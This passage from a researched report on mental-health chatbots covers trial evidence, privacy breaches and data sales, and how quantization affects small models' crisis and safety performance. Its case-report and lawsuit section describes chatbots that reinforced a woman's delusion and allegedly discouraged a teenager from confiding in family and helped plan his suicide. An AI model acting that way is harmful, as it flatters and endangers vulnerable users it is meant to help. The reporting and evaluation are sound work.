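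In a much smaller trial, *Effectiveness of a Fully Automated Mobile Therapeutic Versus a General Chatbot*, Kuta, Novak and colleagues (2026) assigned 147 adults to the therapy chatbot ChatMind, to ordinary ChatGPT or to no intervention for three weeks. Three times a week, the ChatGPT group talked to it about whatever was bothering them, with only its built-in safety systems to protect them. Both chatbots reduced PHQ-9 depression scores compared with no intervention, by almost the same amount (d = 0.47 for ChatMind and 0.44 for ChatGPT). Neither had a clear effect on anxiety, wellbeing or scores on a second depression questionnaire.

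This result doesn't prove that ChatMind and ChatGPT are equally good. The planned sample was large enough to detect only a very large effect, and 39% of the ChatMind group finished all their sessions, against 62% of the ChatGPT group. Still, the trial provides some of the only direct evidence on whether banning therapy apps would push people towards something worse, and it showed no sign that ChatGPT is worse for mildly troubled adults. It provides very little evidence about people who are seriously ill, because it excluded anyone in psychiatric treatment.

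Two other trials found no benefit over their control groups. Huang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *AI Versus Human-Delivered Online Cognitive Behavioral Therapy for Anxiety Symptoms*, gave 90 anxious young adults in China a chatbot, a trained student counsellor or no treatment for four weeks. In the main analysis, neither treatment clearly outperformed no treatment. The chatbot group also felt they had benefited less than the counsellor group did. Prejudice against machines can't explain this difference, because both groups were told their therapist was an AI. The chatbot used GPT-3.5, which was already old when the trial ran in 2024.

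*Real-World Testing of an Artificial Intelligence Conversational Agent as an Early Intervention* (Meinert, Milne-Ives and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial of the app Wysa among people waiting for talking therapy on the National Health Service (NHS) in London. Depression scores fell by about 2.6 points with or without the app. The researchers wanted 480 participants but randomised 76 and had data for only 46 at the end, so the trial could have missed a three-point benefit or harm. The version tested also drew on a library of predetermined content, and most of its users had started NHS therapy by the end of the trial. The trial shows more about the difficulty of running such a study in a busy service than about what a modern chatbot can do.

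Healthy users may benefit less. A trial at several universities, *AI for Proactive Mental Health* (2026), found that a wellbeing app improved students' mindfulness and flourishing but had no effect on depression, anxiety or stress. In *GenAI-DBT*, Ye, Chen and colleagues (2026) found that messages from students who used a chatbot for practising therapy skills became more positive than those from students who used an ordinary chatbot. The study had only 45 students, split between three groups, and the researchers don't claim to have shown a clinical benefit.

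### Do the later results confirm the first one?

Trials suggest that chatbots help modestly with depression and less, if at all, with anxiety. *The effectiveness of AI-based cognitive behavioral therapy chatbots for anxiety and depression*, a meta-analysis from November 2026, pooled ten trials with 1,301 participants and found an effect of 0.40 on depression. The eight trials that measured anxiety showed essentially no effect (0.03). *The use of chatbots as interventions for mental health conditions*, a review of earlier reviews, lists an analysis of 18 trials with effects of 0.26 for depression and 0.19 for anxiety. That analysis covers trials from 2016 to 2024, so many of its chatbots were probably much simpler than today's. It also likens the effect on depression to that of face-to-face therapy, although 14 of the 18 comparison groups got only reading material, information, a place on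 a waiting list or no treatment.

Chatbots therefore seem likely to help modestly with mild or moderate depression, compared with doing nothing. The evidence on anxiety is conflicting, since Kai and Therabot helped but most other chatbots apparently didn't. The evidence on both conditions is also short-term. *Efficacy of artificial intelligence-driven conversational agents (chatbots) for mental health promotion*, a review of trials with students, found interventions lasting from about a week to 16 weeks, whereas depression can return years later.

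Makers sometimes offer studies of their own users instead. *Mental Health Generative AI is Safe, Promotes Social Health, and Reduces Depression* (Hull, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) followed 305 adults who chose to use a mental-health chatbot over four months in 2025. Hull is the psychologist who spoke to the FDA's advisers for Slingshot AI. The study had no control group to show how much users would have improved anyway. In the Therabot trial, people on the waiting list improved by four points in eight weeks without a chatbot. A study like Hull's can find problems in everyday use, but it can't support the title's claim that the chatbot reduces depression.

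Small trials can't rule out rare harms. Kuta and colleagues reported no safety incidents among 104 people assigned to a chatbot, but the true rate could be as high as about 3%. The Kai trial excluded people with psychosis or acute suicidality, and the Wysa trial excluded anyone with suicidal thoughts. Most of the evidence of benefit therefore comes from people with milder problems, while the most serious reports of harm concern people in crisis.

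### Signs of crisis among ChatGPT's users

In October 2025, OpenAI estimated how common suicidal intent, psychosis and mania were among ChatGPT's weekly users, which gives some idea of how many people in crisis use a general-purpose chatbot. It also estimated that 0.15% of users showed heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT.

OpenAI's own classifiers produced these figures, and small errors matter when counting something rare. If a classifier wrongly flagged 0.1% of users, those errors would equal two-thirds of the 0.15% whom OpenAI counted as showing suicidal intent. Classifiers are also likely to miss people who only hint at what they mean, which would lower the figure. OpenAI warned that such conversations are hard to detect and measure.

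Even a perfect count wouldn't show that ChatGPT made anyone suicidal. In the US government's 2023 household survey, about 5% of adults said they had seriously considered suicide in the past year, so many of these users would have had such thoughts anyway. The estimates do show that a company with hundreds of millions of users is handling crises on a scale no health service does, but they can't show how many of those people it helped.

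### Loneliness and dependence

Heavy users of chatbots tend to be lonelier, but it's hard to tell which causes which. In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (2025), researchers from MIT and OpenAI followed 981 people who used ChatGPT for four weeks. Those who used it most each day ended up lonelier, more dependent on it and less sociable. The researchers randomly assigned the type of chatbot and conversation, but participants chose how long to use it, so lonely people may have used it more.

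The Kai trial suggests that this happens. Shoshani and colleagues measured loneliness before anyone had the app, and the loneliest students then used it for about two hours a week, twice as long as the least lonely. Their anxiety also fell further. This is encouraging, but the researchers used loneliness only as a baseline measure, so the result doesn't show whether these students became less lonely. They could have felt calmer without spending more time with other people.

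Dominic Candido, a psychologist with no role in Therabot, told Valley News that round-the-clock access could create dependence. He deliberately makes himself available to patients for emergencies but not for every question. Heinz acknowledged that some Therabot users formed a bond with the program and were disappointed when the trial ended. He said his team plans a formal hand-off at the end of each study, and pointed out that patients can also become too dependent on human therapists. A useful trial would measure users' anxiety and also whether they see friends less or cope worse when the app is unavailable.

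### Case reports and lawsuits

Case reports show in more detail how a chatbot can contribute to illness. In 2025, psychiatrists at the University of California, San Francisco, described a 26-year-old woman with no history of psychosis who came to believe she could communicate with her dead brother through a chatbot. In her chat logs, the chatbot encouraged the belief and told her she wasn't crazy. She recovered in hospital with antipsychotic medication but relapsed three months later.

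The logs are good evidence that the chatbot reinforced her delusion. They can't establish that it caused the psychosis, because she was also short of sleep and taking prescribed stimulants, both of which can contribute to psychosis. Before her relapse, she had stopped the antipsychotic, restarted the stimulants and returned to long chats. A case report also can't show how often this happens, because doctors tend to write up striking cases and not those in which a chatbot talked someone out of a delusion.

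Lawsuits over deaths have made more conversations public. Megan Garcia sued Character.AI in 2024 after her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer, killed himself. He had been talking with one of its characters for months. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida let most of her claims proceed. Character.AI and Google, also a defendant, agreed in January 2026 to settle her case and several other families' suits. The settlement does not establish whether the chatbot caused Setzer's death.

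The parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian, sued OpenAI in August 2025. They allege that ChatGPT discouraged him from confiding in his family and helped him plan his suicide. OpenAI denied responsibility in November, arguing that he had suicidal thoughts long before he used ChatGPT, had broken its terms of use, and had received more than 100 messages directing him to seek help. Seven more suits against OpenAI were filed that month, four of them over deaths.

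These allegations and denials are unproven. But if OpenAI's count is right, a chatbot can recommend help repeatedly without getting a teenager to another person, so the simplest measure in the crisis tests, whether a chatbot recommends outside help, misses a lot about safety. Courts can also order companies to produce complete conversations and internal safety records, which outside researchers seldom see. However, court cases come from families who discovered the chats and found a lawyer, so they can't show how often chatbots contribute to a death.

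### The care people would otherwise get

Whether a chatbot is good enough depends partly on what it replaces. Kuta and colleagues cite estimates that fewer than half of adults with a mental illness get any treatment, even in rich countries. Only 23% of people with depression in those countries get minimally adequate treatment, compared with 8% in poorer countries. For people who would otherwise get no treatment, a trial that compares a chatbot with a waiting list is much closer to their real choice than a comparison with the best therapist. Their situation still isn't quite the same, because people on a waiting list know that help is coming.

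Trials that compare a chatbot with a waiting list don't show whether someone who could see a therapist would do better with the chatbot. Mind's survey suggests that many people choose AI even when formal support is available. If a chatbot draws people away from treatment that would have worked better, it can harm them even while their scores improve. A health service would need to compare the chatbot with the care it offers.

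Such comparisons should count everyone offered help, including those who never start. UCLA describes a study in which about 74% of college students given access to a digital programme started it, while 30% of those referred to a campus clinic had at least one therapy session or a new prescription. If the clinic cured half of those who attended and the programme cured a quarter of those who started, then out of 100 students offered each, the referral would cure 15 and the programme 18 or 19. The programme was apparently not an AI chatbot, but the same calculation applies to one.

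But that advantage could easily disappear. By week 12, only 61% of the Kai group were still active, even with reminders and a research team supporting the app. In the London Wysa study, 99 of the 625 patients invited agreed to take part.

Harm should also be judged against what would have happened without the chatbot. If a chatbot doesn't recognize that a man's messages are suicidal, he may be no worse off than if he had told nobody, but he is worse off if he would otherwise have told his sister, or if the chatbot helps him write a suicide note. Someone developing mania might well be safer with no chatbot than with one that praises every plan.

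A health service with a long waiting list could measure many of these benefits and harms by giving randomly chosen patients a chatbot months before the others. It could use medical records to compare hospital admissions, suicide attempts, deaths and the number of people starting therapy in each group. The records would also cover patients who stopped using the app or answering questionnaires. Because the worst outcomes are rare, the study would need tens of thousands of patients, so several services would probably have to run it together.

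## What has happened to confidential disclosures

A study that follows tens of thousands of patients through their medical records depends on patients trusting services to keep those records private. Companies that host chatbots ask for the same trust. Several of the worst betrayals of that trust happened without AI, at companies that held the same kind of information people now type into chatbots.

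### Theft and extortion at Vastaamo

Vastaamo, a Finnish chain of psychotherapy clinics, kept patients' details and therapists' notes in a record system it had built itself. In November 2018 a hacker, Aleksanteri Kivimäki, copied the whole patient database. Investigators later found that Vastaamo had left the database reachable from the internet, with an administrator account that had no password.

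Nobody outside knew until autumn 2020, when he demanded 40 bitcoin (about €450,000) from the company and began publishing records. According to the charges in the district court's judgment (*Tuomio R23 3965*, oikeus.fi), he meant to release records for 100 patients at a time, but an error in his commands published everything at once. He also emailed patients, demanding €200 each, or €500 if they didn't pay within a day. The database covered about 33,000 people, and more than 24,000 reported receiving demands, according to The Record's *Finland issues wanted notice for hacker behind massive psychotherapy data breach*. Many were children or people in treatment for severe trauma. Prosecutors said about 20 patients paid, SecurityWeek reported.

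In 2024 the district court sentenced Kivimäki, who denies all the charges, to six years and three months in prison. AP reported that the court found him guilty of nearly 21,000 attempts at aggravated blackmail. Kaleva's *Aleksanteri Kivimäki on etsintäkuulutettu* (2026) reports that an appeal court raised the sentence to six years and eleven months in February 2026, and that the Supreme Court refused to hear his appeal on 13 July. By then he was free, having served most of the sentence in custody, and police issued a wanted notice. His lawyer believes he is abroad.

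Vastaamo's patients have received little compensation. *Vastaamo-uhrien korvausten maksimi 2 000 euroon* (Piiroinen, 2026) reports that Finland's Insurance Court set compensation for suffering at €1,000 to €2,000, depending on how sensitive the person's records were. Vastaamo went bankrupt in 2021. CyberMaterial's *Court Clears Former Vastaamo CEO* reports that an appeal court overturned former chief executive Ville Tapio's conviction for a data-protection offence.

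A firewall and a password would probably have stopped this theft. Encrypting the notes, with the key stored elsewhere, would have made a stolen copy much less useful. There appears to be no publicly known theft on this scale from an AI therapy service in 2025 or 2026, but one could expose more about each person, because a chatbot's log contains every word the patient typed, while a therapist's note summarises a session in a few lines.

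### Sharing with advertisers

BetterHelp, which connects people with human therapists online, gave users' data to advertisers while promising to keep it private. The FTC alleged that between 2017 and 2020 the company disclosed email addresses, IP addresses and some answers from its intake questionnaire to Facebook, Snapchat, Criteo and Pinterest. For instance, it told Facebook which users had been in therapy before, so Facebook could show ads to similar people. It uploaded more than 7 million email addresses to Facebook, which matched over 4 million of them to its own users.

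BetterHelp had hashed the addresses, turning each into a fixed string of characters that is hard to reverse. Facebook could still identify people by applying the same hash to its own users' addresses and looking for matching strings. A vendor's assurance that it shares only hashed data therefore gives patients very little protection.

In 2023 BetterHelp agreed to pay $7.8 million and to stop sharing health data for advertising. It admitted no wrongdoing and described its practices as standard for the industry. If so, the privacy problem extends beyond BetterHelp.

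Cerebral, an online provider of therapy and psychiatric medication, exposed more sensitive details. According to the FTC's 2024 complaint, tracking tools on its website and apps sent information on nearly 3.2 million people to companies including LinkedIn, Snapchat and TikTok. The information included names, prescription histories and insurance details. Cerebral also mailed promotional postcards without envelopes to more than 6,000 patients, and the wording appeared to reveal their treatment. Some staff kept their access to patient records after leaving.

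Cerebral agreed to pay $5.1 million in refunds and a $10 million penalty. The FTC suspended all but $2 million of the penalty because the company couldn't afford it. The settlement also barred Cerebral from using health information for most advertising.

Neither case involved an AI chatbot or the text of therapy sessions. But a tracking tool works the same way on a chatbot's sign-up page, and revealing that someone is looking for help with depression already discloses health information. The main safeguard is to leave advertising trackers out of any page or app where people enter health information.

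### When a court wants the chats

In May 2025 a federal magistrate judge in New York, Ona Wang, ordered OpenAI to keep ChatGPT conversations that it would otherwise have deleted. *The New York Times* had sued OpenAI for copyright infringement and argued that deleted chats might contain evidence, for example of users getting around its paywall. The order also affected users who had no part in the dispute, including any who had deleted a conversation about an affair or a suicide attempt.

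The order covered ChatGPT's Free, Plus, Pro and Team accounts, which hundreds of millions of people used, and business customers who sent data through the API without zero retention. It didn't cover ChatGPT Enterprise or Edu, or API customers with zero retention. This matters to any clinic choosing a contract because the order suspended OpenAI's promise to delete chats within 30 days, but OpenAI had no stored chats to preserve for customers whose conversations it never logged.

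OpenAI's duty to keep new chats ended on 26 September 2025, but it still had to keep the chats it had already saved under legal hold. In November, Wang ordered OpenAI to give the plaintiffs a sample of 20 million de-identified conversations, and a district judge upheld that order in January 2026. The plaintiffs' lawyers and experts may use the sample only under confidentiality rules, but what users wrote could still identify some of them.

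Prosecutors can also use a person's own chats against them. In *United States v. Heppner*, a fraud case, the defendant had used Claude to work through his legal position before sharing the results with his lawyers. Agents found the documents when they searched his home and seized his devices. In February 2026 Judge Jed Rakoff ruled that attorney–client privilege didn't protect them, because Claude is not a lawyer and the defendant couldn't reasonably expect confidentiality when Anthropic had told users in its privacy policy that it might disclose their data. The case wasn't about mental health, but a court could apply similar reasoning to someone who treats a consumer chatbot as a therapist.

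### Should conversations with AI be privileged?

In July 2025, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, called for conversations with AI to have something like therapist-patient privilege. He pointed out that people tell ChatGPT very personal things, and that a court could make OpenAI hand over those conversations.

The US Supreme Court recognised a psychotherapist–patient privilege in federal courts in *Jaffee v. Redmond* (1996). A police officer had seen a licensed social worker for counselling after shooting a man, and the man's family wanted the notes. The Court refused, reasoning mainly that therapy works only if patients can speak freely, and that courts lose little evidence by protecting those conversations because patients wouldn't say the damaging things without the privilege.

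The first reason applies fairly well to someone who relies on a chatbot for support. The second is weaker, since people already confide in chatbots even though no legal privilege protects those conversations. But many may not know that, and they could stop confiding as more chats are used in court.

A privilege could also protect the company rather than the user if the company controlled it. Families suing OpenAI and Character.AI over deaths rely on chat logs, which the companies could then keep out of court. OpenAI also has its own reasons to resist handing over conversations in copyright cases. A sensible privilege would belong to the user, as a patient's does, and pass to the family or estate after a death.

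Legislators would still have to decide which conversations a privilege covers, since a person may ask the same assistant about a tax return and a panic attack in one sitting. It would be easier to start with chatbots that a licensed clinician provides as part of treatment, where a court might extend the existing privilege anyway, but that would leave out most people who use chatbots for support. Even a broad privilege would apply only to legal proceedings and wouldn't protect the conversations from a hacker or a new owner of the company.

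### Character.AI's chats change hands

Character.AI filed for bankruptcy in October 2026 and put its platform up for sale. The company stores every exchange on its servers (TechSpot, *42 state attorneys general move to block Character.AI's sale of user chats*, 2026), so the sale included years of conversations.

Some Character.AI characters had promised users confidentiality. *Character.AI’s December Bankruptcy Sale is Too Soon to Protect Kids’ Data* (Jones, 2026) quotes a therapist character that told consumer groups' testers, "Anything you share here stays just between you and me." But the US Justice Department's bankruptcy office called the company's privacy policy "ambiguous" and read it as allowing the sale of at least some chats, according to *DOJ raises privacy concerns over potential sale of Character.AI chats* (Smalley, 2026).

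In November, 42 attorneys general, from 41 states and the District of Columbia, objected to the sale. According to the Illinois Attorney General's *Attorney General Raoul Challenges Plan to Auction Off Character.AI Users’ Private Chats* (2026), the chats on offer came from more than 21 million US accounts, over 2.1 million of them registered to minors. They include conversations with "therapist" and "physician" characters about self-harm, eating disorders and suicidal thoughts. Each chat is linked to the user's profile and IP address, and to a risk score if Character.AI had flagged the user. A future owner could use these scores, which were meant to help the company protect people in danger, to find the most vulnerable users.

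The first contract, signed on 16 November for $10 million, gave users little protection. Rijo (2026), in *Character.ai's $10m sale hinges on moving chats without further consent*, reports that Character.AI's assurances to the buyer about user consent and age checks would lapse when the sale closed. The sale depended on the court allowing the chats to be transferred without asking users for consent again, and the buyer made no commitment about privacy afterwards. The attorneys general complained that the buyer wouldn't have to honour deletion requests and could resell the chats.

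The buyer, Smirks and Pangs Acquisition, had existed for one day when Character.AI chose it as the opening bidder. Harrison Dupré (2026) recounts in *Bankrupt Chatbot Startup Looking to Sell Troves of Child Data* that the judge made Character.AI reveal that an investment firm called Octave Advisors was behind the bidder. The court also ordered that an independent privacy ombudsman advise it on any sale, according to Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Chat Logs Sale* (2026).

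Smirks and Pangs won the auction in December with a bid of over $32 million. In *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026), Character.AI denies that it is selling data to a data buyer. It says chats are moving with the platform so that people can keep using their accounts, and that under-18s' accounts and data will not transfer. Disney is separately paying $20 million for assets that include a licence to some of the company's intellectual property. The court was due to consider both sales on 7 and 8 December.

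Excluding minors improves on the terms that the attorneys general attacked, but it leaves roughly 19 million US accounts in the transfer, and some of those probably belong to teenagers who lied about their age. Adults also need an enforceable right to delete their chats before the transfer, which the buyer's stated commitment to high privacy standards doesn't give them. The court could make such protections a condition of approval. When the genetic-testing company 23andMe went bankrupt in 2025, its buyer agreed to keep the existing privacy policy and let customers delete their data.

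### Chats made public by accident

In 2025, ChatGPT users who shared a conversation by link could tick a box to make it "discoverable", and some apparently didn't realise that this let search engines list it. *Fast Company* found nearly 4,500 such conversations through Google, including some about mental health, and OpenAI removed the option on 31 July. In August, *Forbes* reported that Google had indexed more than 370,000 shared conversations with Grok, xAI's chatbot. Clearer warnings would help, but keeping shared pages out of search engines and making links expire is safer.

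Badly configured storage can expose users' conversations even if they never shared them with anyone else. In early 2026, 404 Media reported that a researcher had been able to access about 300 million messages from more than 25 million users of Chat & Ask AI, an app that runs on other companies' models. Some users had asked how to kill themselves. The app maker had misconfigured the access rules on its own database, so zero retention at the model provider would not have prevented the exposure. Testing those rules from an ordinary user's account before launch should have revealed the problem.

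The same mistake can expose records of conventional therapy. In 2024 the security researcher Jeremiah Fowler found an unprotected database belonging to Confidant Health, an American telehealth company that treats addiction. The database held recordings of therapy sessions and psychiatric intake notes. The number of patients affected is unclear, and the exposure doesn't prove that a criminal copied the data. None of these accidental exposures appears to have led to a published penalty.

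### What would local deployment or quick deletion have prevented?

These cases are useful for checking which protections would have worked, but they don't give a failure rate for hosted services. Companies may not detect or disclose a breach, and the Vastaamo theft stayed hidden for almost two years. Nobody has a reliable count of the services that kept their users' disclosures confidential.

The table compares keeping the model and the chats on the user's phone with keeping both on a company's servers and deleting the chats after 30 days.

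| Case | AI chats exposed? | Model and chats on the phone | Deletion after 30 days alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vastaamo | No | No help; therapists would still keep records | No help; clinics must keep treatment records |
| BetterHelp and Cerebral | No | Helps only if the app contains no trackers | No help; the companies passed on data while people were using the services |
| OpenAI preservation order | Yes | Would have prevented it | No help; the court suspended deletion |
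| *Heppner* | Yes | No help; agents seized his own devices | No help with copies he had saved |
| Character.AI sale | Yes | Would have prevented it | Would have left about a month of chats to sell |
| Shared ChatGPT and Grok links | Yes | Little help once a user publishes a chat | Helps only if the public page expires too |
| Chat & Ask AI | Yes | Would have prevented it | Would have greatly reduced it |
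| Confidant Health | No | No help with the clinic's own recordings | Would have reduced it if staff deleted recordings after writing notes |

Local deployment would have helped most where a company had collected chats it didn't need for treatment. Short retention would also have limited the damage in some of these cases, but people return to Character.AI partly to continue relationships with its characters that have lasted months, and many would object if their history vanished every 30 days. An app could keep that history on the phone and send the hosted model only what it needs for each reply, with the provider retaining nothing. Character.AI would then have had very little to sell, and users could still have talked to a model too large for their phones.

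A clinic that runs the model on its own server is not exposed to the model provider's litigation or bankruptcy, but it still has to secure all its patients' records itself, as Vastaamo had to.

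## What is lost when a model is shrunk to run locally

Keeping chats off a company's servers usually means using a weaker model, because a phone or an office computer can hold only a small one. Engineers usually quantize the model to make it fit, and some developers also fine-tune it on clinical text to try to make up for its size. Each of these steps can change how the model responds to a patient in danger.

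Model size has the most consistent effect on performance. Quantizing to 8 bits seems to reduce performance very little. The loss from quantizing to 4 bits can range from almost none to a great deal, depending on the model and the method. Clinical fine-tuning helps only sometimes.

### How much a smaller model misses

*K-Bench* (Vowels, Vowels and colleagues, 2026) tested 33 models in 200 simulated conversations, 160 of which involved suicide, self-harm, domestic violence or substance misuse. Its combined-risk score, out of 100, reflects whether a model recognised the danger and asked enough about it. The table shows each model's best score across all the instructions and settings tested.

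| Model | Where it could run | Combined-risk score |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | Anthropic's service only | 96.1 |
| GPT-5.5 | OpenAI's service only | 96.0 |
| Kimi K2.5 | A large hospital server | 94.0 |
| Qwen3-32B | A powerful office computer | 90.8 |
| Qwen3-8B | A laptop or high-memory phone | 84.5 |
| Granite 4.0 H Micro | A recent phone | 70.3 |

A hospital with a large enough server therefore loses very little. Kimi K2.6, which Hokkaido University Hospital runs, scored 92.9. Some hosted models scored lower than a model that a clinic could run itself. Grok 4.5, for instance, scored 88.8, two points below Qwen3-32B.

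The small models' main weakness is in exploring risk, which a buyer could easily miss in a demonstration. Nearly every model scored close to 100 for supportive conversation, but scores for exploring risk ranged from 22 to 93. A small model might reply warmly to the woman who typed that her family would be better off without her, without asking whether she was thinking of killing herself.

The weakest model's score also depended heavily on its instructions. Granite 4.0 H Micro scored 52.4 when the researchers told it only to be a helpful assistant, and 70.3 when they told it to offer warm emotional support and gently clarify anything ambiguous. The emotional-support instructions lowered Qwen3-8B's score by three points.

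Vowels and colleagues ran the models through APIs, so the models' scores don't show how much performance a 4-bit version on a phone would lose. GPT-4o played the patients and graded the conversations, although its grades matched the clinicians' consensus on 94% of items. Kivira Health, whose chief technology officer co-led the study, paid for the benchmark's platform.

Small models look better on everyday questions. *HealthBench-Psych* (Flathers, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) graded 20 models on 610 mental-health conversations. Kimi K2.6 scored 0.627 out of 1, a statistical tie with GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 5. Qwen3-8B scored 0.446, about the same as Claude Haiku 4.5 (0.441), one of Anthropic's cheaper models. On K-Bench, however, Haiku scored 93.4, nine points more than Qwen3-8B. Only 19 of the 610 *HealthBench-Psych* conversations were mainly about suicide or self-harm, so a small model could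 match a hosted one on questions about sleep or antidepressants and still do worse in a crisis.

Flathers and colleagues also found that newer models weren't always better. Kimi K3 scored 0.568, clearly below the older K2.6. A hospital that keeps an older model on its server may not be missing an improvement.

Small models also miss more crises when they screen text. *CRADLE Bench* (Byun, Lipschutz and colleagues, 2025) tested models on 600 Reddit posts that clinicians had labelled for seven kinds of crisis, including suicidal thoughts and child abuse. Averaged across categories, GPT-5 found 88% of cases, the open-weight gpt-oss-120b 72%, and Qwen3-8B 51%. The comparison may somewhat favour the hosted models. An expert rechecked 131 posts because the clinicians' labels disagreed with GPT and Claude models, so any corrections were more likely to help those models than the others.

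### How rounding changes a model

Quantization replaces each parameter with the nearest value on a coarser scale. Suppose a group of four parameters has the values 0.889, −0.400, 0.150 and 0.050. In a simple 8-bit scheme, the software stores each one as a whole number of steps between −127 and 127. It sets the step so that the largest parameter just fits:

step at 8 bits = 0.889 ÷ 127 = 0.007

At 4 bits, the whole numbers run only from −7 to 7, so the step is much larger:

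step at 4 bits = 0.889 ÷ 7 = 0.127

| Original value | Steps at 8 bits | Value at 8 bits | Steps at 4 bits | Value at 4 bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.889 | 127 | 0.889 | 7 | 0.889 |
| −0.400 | −57 | −0.399 | −3 | −0.381 |
| 0.150 | 21 | 0.147 | 1 | 0.127 |
| 0.050 | 7 | 0.049 | 0 | 0 |

If part of the model added these four parameters together, the sum would fall from 0.689 to 0.686 at 8 bits and to 0.635 at 4 bits. The smallest parameter becomes zero at 4 bits.

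One unusually large parameter makes the rounding step coarser for every other parameter in its group, so engineers keep the groups small, often 64 or 128 parameters, and give each its own step. Some methods also use sample text to find the rounding that changes the model's output least. Two 4-bit versions of the same model can therefore contain quite different errors.

Many of the errors cancel out across billions of parameters. But when a model is almost equally likely to start a reply with either of two words, a tiny error can change which one it picks, and the rest of the reply may then differ. *Is 4-Bit Quantization More Than Noise to a Chat Model's Safety Behaviour?* (Kaya, 2026) compared 8-bit versions of three small models with the originals. In one test, the replies matched word for word on only 7% to 35% of prompts. An AI judge's verdict on whether a reply was harmful changed for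 3% to 10% of prompts, but the changes went in both directions and the overall rate of harmful replies hardly moved. A single case that the original passes and the compressed model fails is therefore very weak evidence that compression made the model less safe.

### What models lost at 8 bits and at 4 bits

Twagirayezu and Mitra (2026), in *The Effect of Quantization on Clinical Benchmarks*, tested five models with 7 to 8 billion parameters at 16, 8 and 4 bits. Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B are general-purpose models, while BioMistral-7B, Meditron-7B and Med42-8B had extra medical training. The researchers used five benchmarks:

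- MedQA, with 1,273 questions in the style of the US medical licensing exam;
- MedMCQA, with 1,000 questions from Indian medical entrance exams;
- Med-HALT, with 1,000 questions on telling correct medical answers from false ones;
- 150 open-ended health conversations from HealthBench, 19 of them emergencies;
- MedSafetyBench, with 450 harmful medical requests that a model should refuse.

They express each change as a percentage of the model's original score:

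change = (compressed score − original score) ÷ original score × 100

At 8 bits, no model lost more than 1.9% on the three multiple-choice tests, and that largest loss came from BioMistral getting four fewer questions right out of 1,000. Losses on the conversations were slightly larger, at 3.5% for Llama and 2.6% for Qwen, and Qwen lost 9.4% on the emergencies. Twagirayezu and Mitra call 8-bit quantization "universally safe", which is a stronger claim than the emergency result supports.

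At 4 bits the results varied much more. Two of the medical models couldn't hold a conversation well enough to take the HealthBench test.

| Change at 4 bits | MedQA | MedMCQA | Med-HALT | All conversations | Emergencies only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | −0.4% | −11.2% | −1.7% | −23.0% | −2.6% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | −1.2% | −1.7% | 0% | −3.0% | −26.8% |
| Med42-8B | −6.8% | −4.4% | −3.8% | +9.3% | −1.5% |
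| BioMistral-7B | +0.8% | −19.7% | +0.6% | Not tested | Not tested |
| Meditron-7B | 0% | 0% | 0% | Not tested | Not tested |

Qwen's results are the most worrying for a buyer because its exam scores barely changed while its score on emergencies fell from 0.289 to 0.212. But that drop could easily be chance, since there were only 19 emergencies and the uncertainty range for the original score alone is 0.09 to 0.49.

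Llama's score on the 150 conversations fell from 0.494 to 0.380, a drop that is harder to attribute to chance because of the larger sample. But each model graded its own replies, so quantization might have made Llama's grading harsher, its advice worse, or both. Med42 apparently improved by 9.3% when compressed, which Twagirayezu and Mitra attribute to self-grading. Self-grading could also explain some of Llama's drop.

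The researchers don't discuss why some exam scores were below chance before any compression. MedMCQA questions have four options, so guessing should give about 25%, but Llama scored 17.8% and BioMistral 21.3%. This suggests that the test software often misread the models' answers. BioMistral's 19.7% loss is a fall from 21.3% to 17.1%, both below chance, so it's weak evidence for the researchers' conclusion that medical training doesn't protect a model from compression damage. Meditron's unchanged score on Med-HALT is also weak evidence that it withstands compression. It scored exactly 50% at every precision, which a model could do by always giving the same answer.

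The choice of model affected how often harmful requests were refused more than the number of bits did. Before compression, refusal rates ranged from 10% to 75% across models. Qwen's rate fell from 37.3% to 30.7% at 4 bits, even though its exam scores had held up well.

Twagirayezu and Mitra also tried to repair the 4-bit versions. When they used medical exam questions as the sample text to guide rounding, Llama's MedQA score fell to about half the original, while Med42's MedMCQA score more than doubled. Compression can't add medical knowledge, so the doubling probably reflects a change in how Med42 formatted its answers. Extra training on 1,000 exam questions also raised some scores and lowered others. A clinic should retest a repaired model as if it were new.

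All five models are at least a generation old, and the conversations covered health in general. In *Investigating the Impact of Quantization Methods on the Safety and Reliability*, Kharinaev, Moskvoretskii and colleagues (2025) report separate results for multiple-choice questions on mental health. They compressed two models, using three methods at 4 bits and two at 2 bits.

| Mental-health questions, score out of 100 | Llama-3.1-8B | Mistral-7B |
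|---|---|---|
| Original, 16 bits | 87.0 | 73.9 |
| 4 bits, best method | 83.9 | 74.1 |
| 4 bits, worst method | 74.7 | 68.5 |
| 2 bits, best method | 69.9 | 68.8 |
| 2 bits, worst method | 65.6 | 61.0 |

Llama lost three points with the best 4-bit compression method and twelve with the worst. Gemma 2, an uncompressed model with 27 billion parameters, scored 89.0, two points more than the original Llama. On this test, using a much smaller model was therefore better than compressing Llama with a poor method. But the questions test what a model knows about safety, and a model that picks the right option may still reply badly to a distressed person.

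### Why the number of bits isn't enough to go on

A compressed model can still write well but refuse fewer harmful requests, so checking its writing quality is not enough to show that it is still safe. *Quality Is Not a Safety Proxy Under Quantization* (Kadadekar, 2026) tested 51 versions of six models, the largest with about 7 billion parameters. In nine versions, text quality improved or stayed within two percentage points of the original, while the refusal rate for harmful requests fell by at least ten points. In the worst case, the refusal rate of a Llama model with 1 billion parameters fell by 68 points, although its quality score rose by eight.

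Seven of those nine were among the 11 versions made with AWQ and GPTQ, two common 4-bit methods. Another 4-bit format, Q4_K_M, changed the refusal rate by less than three points in all six models, though Kadadekar still rejected one of the six after the full set of safety checks. AI judges graded the replies. When a second judge relabelled 11,470 replies, none of the nine cases changed category.

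Kaya tested whether such shifts are larger than random errors of the same size would cause. Kaya shuffled a model's real rounding errors, or replaced them with random numbers, and compared the results with the real 4-bit version. The random errors shifted behaviour in both directions, and the average shift was close to zero. The real errors produced a clear shift in two of the three models, and reversing their signs tended to reverse the shift.

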